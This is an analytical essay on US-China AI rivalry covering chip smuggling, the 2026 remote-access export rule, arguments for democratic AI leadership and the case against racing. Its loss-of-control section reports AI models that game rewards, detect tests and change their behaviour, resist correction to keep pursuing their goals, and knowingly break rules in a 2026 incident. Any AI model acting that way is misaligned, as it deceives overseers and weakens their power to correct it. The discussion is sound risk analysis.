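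The estimate from the Chinese side multiplies the number of black-market dealers counted by journalists by the number of chips a dealer seems to sell in a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which gives a median of 700,000. Combining the two estimates gives about 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure is about a third of all the compute China had.

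Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the documented total: Megaspeed and an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Most of the allegations remain unproven, and Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. The estimate depends even more on the assumed detection rate, which Epoch AI based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. It considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Still, an earlier estimate by the analyst Aqib Zakaria for the newsletter ChinaTalk came to 452,000, well within Epoch AI's range. The chips that Washington approved for Chinese companies in the six months to May 2026 would, if all delivered, have provided more compute than Epoch AI's middle estimate for two years of smuggling.

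These figures leave out rented chips, which may matter more. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent use of 15,000 Blackwell chips owned by a Japanese cloud company. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres, and many Chinese customers there have contracts of five to seven years.

The essay *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* tries to set limits on the total, using Epoch AI's data, in which the main American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. After subtracting what American laboratories rent, it estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million. The essay's main conclusion is that the amount is largely unknown, but even the low end of the range matches the middle estimate for smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much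 Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't get a better estimate until cloud companies have to check who their customers are.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For years, companies could rent Chinese customers chips that they could not legally ship to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009 that cloud computing was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

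A new rule narrowed that gap on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule's stated purpose is to deny companies from "countries of concern" the use of American chips to train advanced models.

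Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule's main obligation. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know, or are aware that it is very likely, that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain customers. These customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, so a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba counts as Chinese.

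Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s or 330 of the stronger B200s. Tencent's Japanese deal is for about 45 times that much compute. Data centres that work together over a network count as one.

Anyone shipping such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also needs a licence, whoever the final customer is, unless the recipient belongs to a company headquartered in the United States.

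| Situation | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|
| A Japanese data centre orders chips and plans to rent 5,000 H200s to ByteDance | The seller needs a licence |
| A Malaysian data centre has been renting that many to ByteDance since 2025 | It must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions" |
| A Japanese data centre rents 500 H200s to its only Chinese customer | No licence, because this is under the threshold |
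| A Brazilian company wants chips for Brazilian customers | The seller needs a licence |
| Microsoft sends chips to its own data centre in Brazil for Brazilian customers | No licence, but the exporter must report the shipment |

The rule requires licences but bans nothing outright, so its effect depends on what officials approve, and the same bureau approved almost 880,000 chips for China earlier in the year. A Chinese company could rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected data centres, though training one large model that way would be difficult. The rule makes an exception for commercial recommenders, presumably the systems that suggest videos or products, and somebody will have to check that customers use the chips for nothing else. It also seems to leave out data centres inside the United States, since chips that never leave the country are not exports. It does not address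 chips that smugglers have already taken to China.

Its legal basis may be weak too. The bureau attached conditions to the chips rather than declaring that renting out compute is an export, and Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's statements about earlier rentals contestable. The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler of New York introduced in 2025, would extend the export-control law to remote access itself. It has passed the House but not the Senate. Other bills would let Congress review chip licences and have the Commerce Department track where chips go.

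The rule fits poorly with the export programme. A company in Brazil or Malaysia that wants to run its own American chips must now apply for a licence, while one that rents from an American cloud company doesn't. That may raise America's market share, but it steers those countries towards renting, which makes them more dependent than owning the chips would.

### Evidence that would settle it

Chinese influence over other countries depends on how many of their people and institutions rely on Chinese AI, so selling American AI or withholding it would have to change that number. The amount of compute in China is only an indirect sign of this reliance.

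The case for selling would be stronger if Chinese companies could buy freely for a few years and Huawei's sales then grew more slowly than they had under restrictions. In that case, Chinese laboratories would also keep writing software for Nvidia's chips first, and foreign users of Chinese models would mostly run them on American hardware. If Huawei grew just as fast either way, America would have gained only revenue from supplying China with compute. The H200 episode doesn't show which outcome is more likely, because Beijing never allowed large-scale imports of the chips. It does show that American permission to sell is not enough to make China dependent.

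Withholding chips would do little to reduce dependence on Chinese AI unless customers switched suppliers, even if Chinese models fell further behind. A bank in Nairobi that runs Qwen on its own machines uses none of China's compute, so a chip shortage in Hangzhou wouldn't interrupt its service. The shortage would affect the bank only later, if Alibaba's next models were poor or late and the bank moved to another supplier. Customers of Chinese hosted services would notice sooner, through higher prices or limits on use. Even if neither group switched, the controls might still have held back China's armed forces.

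Nvidia has stopped its licensed shipments, and the deadline for existing rentals is February 2027. These changes offer a rough test of how much Chinese laboratories relied on rented chips. If they relied on them heavily, their new models should start to arrive later, or improve less, some months after the deadline. If nothing changes, rented compute may never have mattered much, Huawei may have filled the gap, or the laboratories may have found a way round the rule. Telling these explanations apart will require records of who rents what. The rule could help with this, because it requires overseas data centres with customers in China to identify their end users.

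## The case that democracies must lead

The White House wants America to lead mainly for America's benefit. Several people who build AI argue more broadly that democracies should have the most capable AI, because an authoritarian government could use it to make its rule permanent at home and extend its power abroad. If they are right, even a Kenyan with no stake in American power has a reason to want elected governments to control the strongest systems. This bears on the third step of the argument about dependence, because Chinese influence would then be worse than American influence for nearly everyone, not just for Americans.

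### Altman and Aschenbrenner

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made this case in a Washington Post article in July 2024. He wrote that the world had to choose between AI that the United States and its allies develop and share, and AI that authoritarian governments use to "cement and expand their power". "There is no third option," he added, as Ma (2024) reports in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*. Altman feared that if authoritarian governments took the lead, they would force companies in America and elsewhere to hand over their users' data, and would build a new generation of cyberweapons.

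Altman asked for better security, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new ways of setting international norms. OpenAI needed the data centres for its own business. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* also noted an undertone in his article that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself.

Leopold Aschenbrenner had published a longer, more military version of this argument a month earlier. He had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence until the company fired him in April 2024, and he later founded an AI investment fund. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American advantage in the Gulf War. The US-led coalition had weapons two or three decades ahead of Iraq's. It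 destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people.

Aschenbrenner bases his case on democracy's ability to correct mistakes, not on America having better values. He writes that he doesn't know what the right values are, and that this is why he believes in democracy, where people can try out rival ideas. A dictator with superintelligence could fix one set of values in place for good. This is a stronger argument than national pride, but it counts against his own proposal. A coalition with "complete dominance" would be hard to correct too, and Aschenbrenner admits that anyone would struggle to resist using such power. He hopes that America's constitutional tradition would restrain its use.

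Once it was clear that America would win, he would offer China a deal. China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

### Amodei's coalition

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes an "entente" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. This coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep key equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off if they stopped competing with it. He calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

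Amodei expects AI to improve health almost by its nature, but he sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy. AI makes propaganda and surveillance easier, and he thinks the internet may already have helped authoritarian governments more than their opponents. Democracies would therefore have to use their lead deliberately to support democracy. He suggests that they offer people in autocracies information and AI services that their governments lack the technical ability to block.

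Anders Corr, who supports Amodei's plan, explains how it would apply to China in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (2025). Beijing would receive the benefits of AI only if it stopped threatening Taiwan and its other neighbours. Democracies would then use AI to defeat Chinese censorship, so that Chinese citizens could build a movement for democratic reform. But if Beijing expected the second stage, it would have little reason to accept the first, since the Communist Party's leaders presumably care more about staying in power than about benefits such as new medicines. Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference avoids this problem but would leave the Chinese people under a government with superintelligence.

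### The need for human enforcers

All these proposals respond to a fear that AI could remove an old limit on tyranny. A dictator needs police, soldiers, censors and informers, and they sometimes refuse orders. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed within days. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, Amodei argues that autocracies run by AI would not face this limit.

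He describes four tools. Armed drones could defeat foreign armies and follow citizens. Surveillance systems could read everyone's messages and list the people who disagree with the government, including those who have never said so explicitly. A personal AI assistant could get to know someone over years and gradually change their opinions. AI could also advise a ruler on strategy, including how best to use the other three tools. Aschenbrenner adds robotic police and soldiers programmed to obey one leader, which would end the risk of a coup.

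People who don't run AI companies have similar worries. The Georgetown essay *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* argues that AI will weaken the groups that organise against authoritarian rulers. It adds that wealth and power will become more concentrated if machines replace workers. A government that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less to fear from a general strike.

The argument about enforcers is sound but incomplete, because the need for human enforcers was never a reliable limit on rulers. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him and found other units that would go. Current AI also replaces only some of the people involved. It can watch and sort people, but officers still have to make the arrests, and the Chinese government hired large numbers of police for its campaign in Xinjiang despite its cameras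 and databases. Still, a ruler who needed only a tenth as many loyal people could survive refusals much more easily.

Any government could use these tools, but Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as the greatest danger because it combines strong AI, autocratic rule and an existing surveillance state. He ranks democracies that are strong in AI second, undemocratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies, including his own, fourth.

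It is less clear how a democratic lead would prevent automated repression. A government doesn't need the world's best model to read its citizens' messages. If America were two years ahead, China's police would still get each new capability, only two years later. A lead therefore protects other countries from conquest more than it protects people in China from their own government. Amodei partly accepts this. He writes that even if no power could overpower the others, the world might divide into autocratic spheres, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He also wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, some of which he would treat as crimes against humanity.

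### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic turned these ideas into a policy programme in *2028*, published on 14 May 2026. The company expects AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a data center" by 2028, and argues that the political system in which such AI is first built will shape the rules for everyone. It counts a Chinese lead among the greatest threats because of the argument about enforcers. It points out that facial recognition, biometric records and intercepted communications already allow repression in Xinjiang on a scale that people alone could not manage.

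Anthropic also gives a military reason. Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. With access to the model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the weaknesses.

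Anthropic describes competition on four fronts:

- intelligence, or who builds the most capable models
- domestic adoption, or who makes best use of AI in companies and government
- global distribution, or whose AI stack the world economy runs on
- resilience, or who stays politically stable while AI changes the economy

It considers intelligence the most important, because the best models have the largest military effects and also attract customers. But it accepts that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster and selling them more cheaply. Its two scenarios describe how the contest might stand in 2028.

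| | America and its allies pull ahead | China stays close |
|---|---|---|
| American lead in capability | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| Chips | Controls work and the gap in compute widens | Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent American chips |
| Chinese AI abroad | Competes only in a few autocracies | Spreads quickly, above all in poorer countries |
| Cybersecurity | Democracies find and repair their weaknesses first | Chinese military hackers reach critical systems in most countries |
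| Rules for AI | Democracies set them | Authoritarian governments shape them |

In the second scenario, other countries come to depend on Chinese AI. Chinese companies meet demand at home with American chips, which frees older Chinese chips for export. Huawei and Alibaba put those older chips in data centres abroad and use them to run cheap, adequate models. Anthropic expects this dependence to give China's leaders significant influence over the countries that use the models.

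In the second scenario, American models are still a few months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic put the lead at "at least several months" when it wrote the paper, so the outcome it warns against is roughly the gap that existed in May 2026, but in a world where AI can do far more damage. This explains the paper's urgency. Yet Anthropic rejects the word "race" because the contest has no finish line, while calling 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" and wanting to "lock in" a lead. These positions are consistent only if an early lead tends to grow, which Anthropic believes it would because better models help to build their successors.

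Another argument for a large lead by democracies is that it would give developers more time for safety work and make Beijing more willing to discuss safety. A related claim is that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. An American government centre found that when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for comparable American models.

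### The policies and the company behind them

Anthropic asked the US government first to stop chip smuggling, block Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Second, it asked for action against unauthorised distillation, perhaps by clarifying that the practice is illegal and helping American laboratories share information about it. Third, it asked the government to keep promoting exports of American AI. The November 2026 rule on remote access has since met part of the first request.

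Anthropic sells frontier models, and all three policies would help its business against cheaper Chinese competitors. A contributor to The Daily Wire who also wants America to beat China called the paper "self-serving". Nvidia, which profits from selling chips to China, has reached the opposite conclusion about export controls. We can't judge which company is right from their commercial interests, but those interests are a reason to check both companies' claims against evidence from people who sell neither chips nor models.

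The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily complained in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) that Anthropic had recommended tougher measures instead of dialogue. The company does support safety talks with Chinese experts but wants to hold them from a position of strength.

By September Amodei was also calling for slower development, and the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses new commitments from him, OpenAI's leaders and others. He still described a Chinese lead as a grave danger. A freelance policy adviser replied in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), that expecting China to negotiate after such language was unrealistic. Stefan Bauschard accepts in *The Race to What?* (2026) that America can't simply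 stop while China continues, but finds the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to be in, how large it must be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination.

### Are there only two futures?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, criticized the 2028 paper two weeks after it came out. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, he disputes seven of the paper's assumptions, including that new AI capabilities spread through armies and economies within weeks. He also argues that its two scenarios present a false choice in which either democracies follow Anthropic's advice or authoritarian AI wins.

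Ding shares the concern about surveillance, but he thinks it is "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to repression taking hold around the world. To draw that conclusion, one has to assume that a technology spreads its makers' political system. Americans once assumed this about the internet, which they expected to spread democracy. Ding quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who argue that an internet on the Chinese model should be no more likely to increase repression by governments that "have not already embraced authoritarianism".

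He also doubts that purely American or purely Chinese AI exists. The American search company Perplexity lets subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and it used to offer a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove the censorship. A user of that version was relying on Chinese engineering, American retraining and probably American chips, so it's hard to say which government's values came with it.

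Some people want a future that fits neither scenario. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that everyone should have cheap, open access to the most advanced AI. Liu did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. Anthropic answers that once a model's weights are public, anyone can strip out its safeguards and use it for cyberattacks or weapons. That is a real risk of Liu's proposal, but it is a different danger from authoritarian rule, and Altman was wrong to write as if no third option existed.

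Anthropic could give Ding a better reply than its paper does. It could concede that the scenarios are two points on a scale and that the world will probably land somewhere between them, but add that the argument about enforcers doesn't depend on technology making a democratic government authoritarian. Cheap surveillance would help a president who already wanted to jail the opposition but lacked enough reliable police, even if it wouldn't turn Norway into a dictatorship. Yoo and Mueller's sentence leaves out governments like that president's. In the comments, one of Ding's readers separately objected that Ding had barely considered the possibility of AI improving itself very fast. If it does, past technologies may be a poor guide.

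This reply defends the fear of authoritarian AI, but it weakens the argument that a democratic lead would solve the problem. A president who wants to jail the opposition can use a publicly available model that is good enough, and some American companies would probably sell to him too. Refusing to supply such governments would address the problem more directly than having a model two years ahead.

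### Drexel's three models and the internet

Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, wants America to beat China but thinks most others who share that goal misunderstand how to achieve it. His paper *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026) describes three ways the rivalry could decide what values AI serves.

Drexel calls the most popular view "breakaway dominance". In this view, one country gets so far ahead that its power spreads everywhere and carries its values with it, as British law and language spread with the Industrial Revolution. Leaders who believe this see no need to think about values, because they expect winning to spread them. Drexel considers such a lead unlikely, since Chinese laboratories trail by only months. He adds that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons, which many of the bomb's developers had expected to last, ended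 after four years.

"Encoded values" concerns what developers build into AI and how widely people use it. Chinese rules require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values". Drexel finds nothing as deliberate in the United States, and he thinks some American products, such as tools for deepfakes and targeted political manipulation, may do democracy more harm than good.

His third model, "emergent control regimes", covers rules that rivals negotiate over time because each finds them useful. President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, made the United States look responsible, and pushed the Soviet Union into an expensive competition to build reactors for other countries. Drexel thinks America could gain similar advantages from rules on autonomous weapons or AI in genetics. Amodei also cites Atoms for Peace, but as a model for rewarding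 countries that join his coalition.

Drexel argues that all three processes may operate at once, and that Washington focuses too much on the first. He thinks a technical lead will not spread American values by itself. His best evidence is the internet, which American engineers designed to be decentralised and open, and whose early growth American companies dominated. In 2000 President Clinton joked that controlling it in China would be like nailing jelly to a wall.

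The Chinese government built the world's most sophisticated censorship on existing internet technology, which its inventors had meant to be open. It routed foreign traffic through a few gateways and filtered it there. It made Chinese companies responsible for what their users posted, and it blocked foreign services, which left room for domestic ones that followed its rules. American firms supplied some of the equipment.

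This is strong evidence against the idea that a leading country's values spread on their own, because few countries have led in a technology as completely as America led in the early internet. Drexel believes earlier diplomatic pressure might have changed the outcome, but he offers little support for this, and the Communist Party had strong reasons to resist it.

The same history supports Ding, since an American technology's failure to make China free suggests that a Chinese one needn't make Kenya authoritarian. Drexel and Ding agree that technology doesn't carry values automatically, but disagree about how much Beijing can deliberately spread its values through technology. Drexel points to the censorship tools and "smart city" surveillance systems that China exports. These exports show that autocrats can buy help, but not that buying Chinese equipment will lead a government to censor if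 it had no wish to.

The internet's protocols carry whatever people send, while an AI model comes with answers already trained into it. This difference supports Drexel's argument. Perplexity had the skill to retrain DeepSeek's model, but a school in Nairobi probably doesn't, so its pupils would get the answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square that the developer chose to teach the model.

Whether they get those answers depends on which model the school picks. Anthropic expects the most capable models to attract customers, so a longer lead would also bring a larger share of the world's users. Drexel thinks it more likely that cheap Chinese AI will spread around the world and outsell slightly better American products. A school that only needs help with homework may choose the cheaper model even if the best American one is two years ahead.

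## The case against racing

Altman, Amodei and Aschenbrenner all compare a world led by democracies with a world led by China. Their critics think the attempt to lead is dangerous. If racing makes nuclear war or a runaway AI much more likely, a lead over China may not be worth the risk, even to someone who agrees with everything Amodei writes about Chinese repression. The critics dispute the fifth step of the argument about dependence, that leading takes priority over safety.

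Most critics of racing don't object to America being ahead. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) accept that a lead is useful, but they would weigh it against its drawbacks, as governments do when they regulate drugs or cars. They object to treating speed as so important that it overrides every other concern.

The hurry among companies and governments doesn't show that hurrying is good for them. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares them to cities that are each rushing to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies do the same, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers.

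### Being overtaken, starting a war and losing control

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers, one of which is that the United States might start a race and lose it. They don't think China is racing to superintelligence yet, but it may feel it has to if American officials keep announcing a race.

Moving faster may also fail to extend a country's lead, because its rivals learn from its advances. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors could see that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have it too.

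This evidence is weaker than it looks. With R1, China caught up but did not overtake, and a country can also be overtaken if it doesn't race. The danger of being overtaken counts against racing only if American haste speeds up China at least as much as it speeds up America. That may be true of ideas but is less true of industrial capacity. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades.

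Another danger is war. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, which may tempt a nuclear power to let AI decide when to launch. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system for automating launch decisions. AI is also harder to count than missiles or planes, so two governments could disagree about who is stronger and go to war because both expect to win.

A government might also believe that the balance of power is about to shift against it. If Chinese leaders thought American AI would soon be able to find their submarines and mobile missile launchers, they would have a reason to act while those weapons still worked. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's efforts to find them. But a frightened government may be quick to use force even if Fearon is right.

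Rendall and colleagues are cautious about how likely such a war is. They find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless computing. They also expect officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and an AI race would add to the tension over Taiwan and its chip factories.

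The risk of losing control of AI has no parallel in earlier arms races. In reinforcement learning, a central method of training AI, developers use rewards that only approximate what they want, and capable models often find unintended ways to earn them. Developers mostly can't explain why a model behaves as it does, and many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training. A model might therefore behave well until it met a situation unlike any it had trained on. Tests are a poor safeguard because frontier models can often detect them and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

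A very capable AI with the wrong goal could be dangerous without hating people. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve once the system is switched off, so the AI would have a reason to resist correction. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face as evidence that current systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

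Experts disagree about how far this could go. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such AI might still fail to gain power. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none.

A race would leave less time for research on alignment, the work of making an AI's goals match what people intend. It would also encourage secrecy, making it harder for outsiders to spot mistakes. If developers disagree about whether a system is safe to build, the least cautious one decides for everyone. Some officials already accept less safety in exchange for speed. Arbel and Tokson report that when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to adopt AI quickly, he said that "the risks of not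 moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

People who expect the first superintelligence to give its owner overwhelming power and people who fear it will cause extinction often agree about how soon it will arrive and how capable it will be. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, they disagree about whether its operators could control it. Someone can therefore accept everything Aschenbrenner writes about the power of superintelligence and oppose racing to build it because of that power.

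### Who promotes the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and three colleagues have since traced how technology companies used that story, and one of them presents the findings in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer.

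In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The day after the 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper ad telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022.

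Companies also used China as an argument against regulation. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have made developers test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the AI Action Plan, including in support of looser copyright rules for training data. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke accuse American companies of using the threat of Chinese AGI to justify a race among themselves.

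This is good evidence that companies selling to the Pentagon have a motive to warn about China, but it doesn't show that their warnings are false. They would probably issue the same warnings whether or not the danger was real.

Profit also only partly explains the talk of a race. Some of the people and institutions behind President Biden's chip controls were worried about catastrophic risks from AI and had nothing obvious to sell. Two of the institutions, the RAND Corporation and a Georgetown research centre, received money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses. People in China also talk about AI this way. In 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the *People's Daily* that AI was a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers".

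Talk of a race may help to start one. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. That is one person's remark, but competition with China had also been used to argue against AI rules in Washington six months earlier. When DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks said it proved that Trump was right to revoke Biden's order on AI, because the order had held back American companies without regard to whether China would hold back its own.

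### Lower standards for the sake of speed

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that talk of an AI race has weakened oversight in both countries. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the bargain in which governments drop safety rules now and expect to win the race and fix any problems later.

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, after supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China, but the measure never became law. China dropped a draft licensing requirement from its 2023 rules for generative AI but kept security assessments and strict controls on content. In the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, countries made only one firm commitment, to meet again.

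It is hard to know how much of this the race caused. Companies also lobby against regulation in industries where they can't cite a foreign rival, and governments often sign vague declarations. Fear of China hasn't stopped every safety law. California has since adopted a narrower law, SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish safety policies and protects employees who report violations.

According to Abiri, the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, regulation causes serious delay, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. Abiri doubts all three, and the evidence on delay comes largely from other industries. In Britain, financial companies that completed a regulator's supervised trial scheme attracted 6.6 times as much investment as similar companies. In the United States, the median time to review a new drug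 fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022, while the number of approvals rose.

Both examples show that a well-run regulator needn't be slow, but neither shows that regulation speeds up an industry. Companies that get through a regulator's trial were probably already better than average, and drug reviews became faster after Congress let the regulator charge fees and hire more staff. A badly designed rule can also be expensive. Abiri gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

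### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how even careful people could end up giving up safety for speed.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

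Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it does win, its AI is now a little more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

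s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they are more hostile or more numerous. They take more when µ is large, which means that skill matters more than risk-taking.

The next table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 1, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*. At that value, dropping every precaution gains a team as much as the difference in capability between the best and worst possible teams.

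| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to take extra risks and overtake it.

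American and Chinese developers can test many of each other's models, so their situation is probably closest to the last column. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity, for example through joint projects, or merging teams. They prefer these options to more secrecy, which they note also makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

More teams can make a disaster less likely if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

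The model rests on several assumptions that supporters of racing dispute. It assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although a safer AI may also be more reliable and sell better. It also assumes that nobody can catch up once the first AI is built, that all the teams are equally hostile, and that they all judge the risks correctly. The percentages in the table follow from these assumptions, so they can't be used to estimate how dangerous the real race is. But if the assumptions are even roughly right, developers who all want to avoid a disaster may still accept a large risk of one, because each fears what the others will do.

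### When racing pays: an illustration

A government deciding whether to race has to weigh the risk of losing control of AI against the risk of losing to its rival. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose that the government values control of advanced AI at home at 1 and loss of control at 0. It values control by the rival at r, somewhere in between, which is the same as 1 − e in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Let c be the chance of losing control, and q the chance that the home side leads if nobody loses control. The expected value is then

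(1 − c) × [q + (1 − q) × r]

Without racing, c is 5% and q is 60%. Racing doubles c to 10% and raises q to 80%.

| Value of rival control (r) | Without racing | With racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.570 | 0.720 | Racing |
| 0.5 | 0.760 | 0.810 | Racing |
| 0.75 | 0.855 | 0.855 | Equal |
| 0.9 | 0.912 | 0.882 | Not racing |

Two people who agree on every risk could still disagree about racing if one thinks life under the rival's AI would be half as good as life under their own country's AI, and the other thinks it would be nearly as good.

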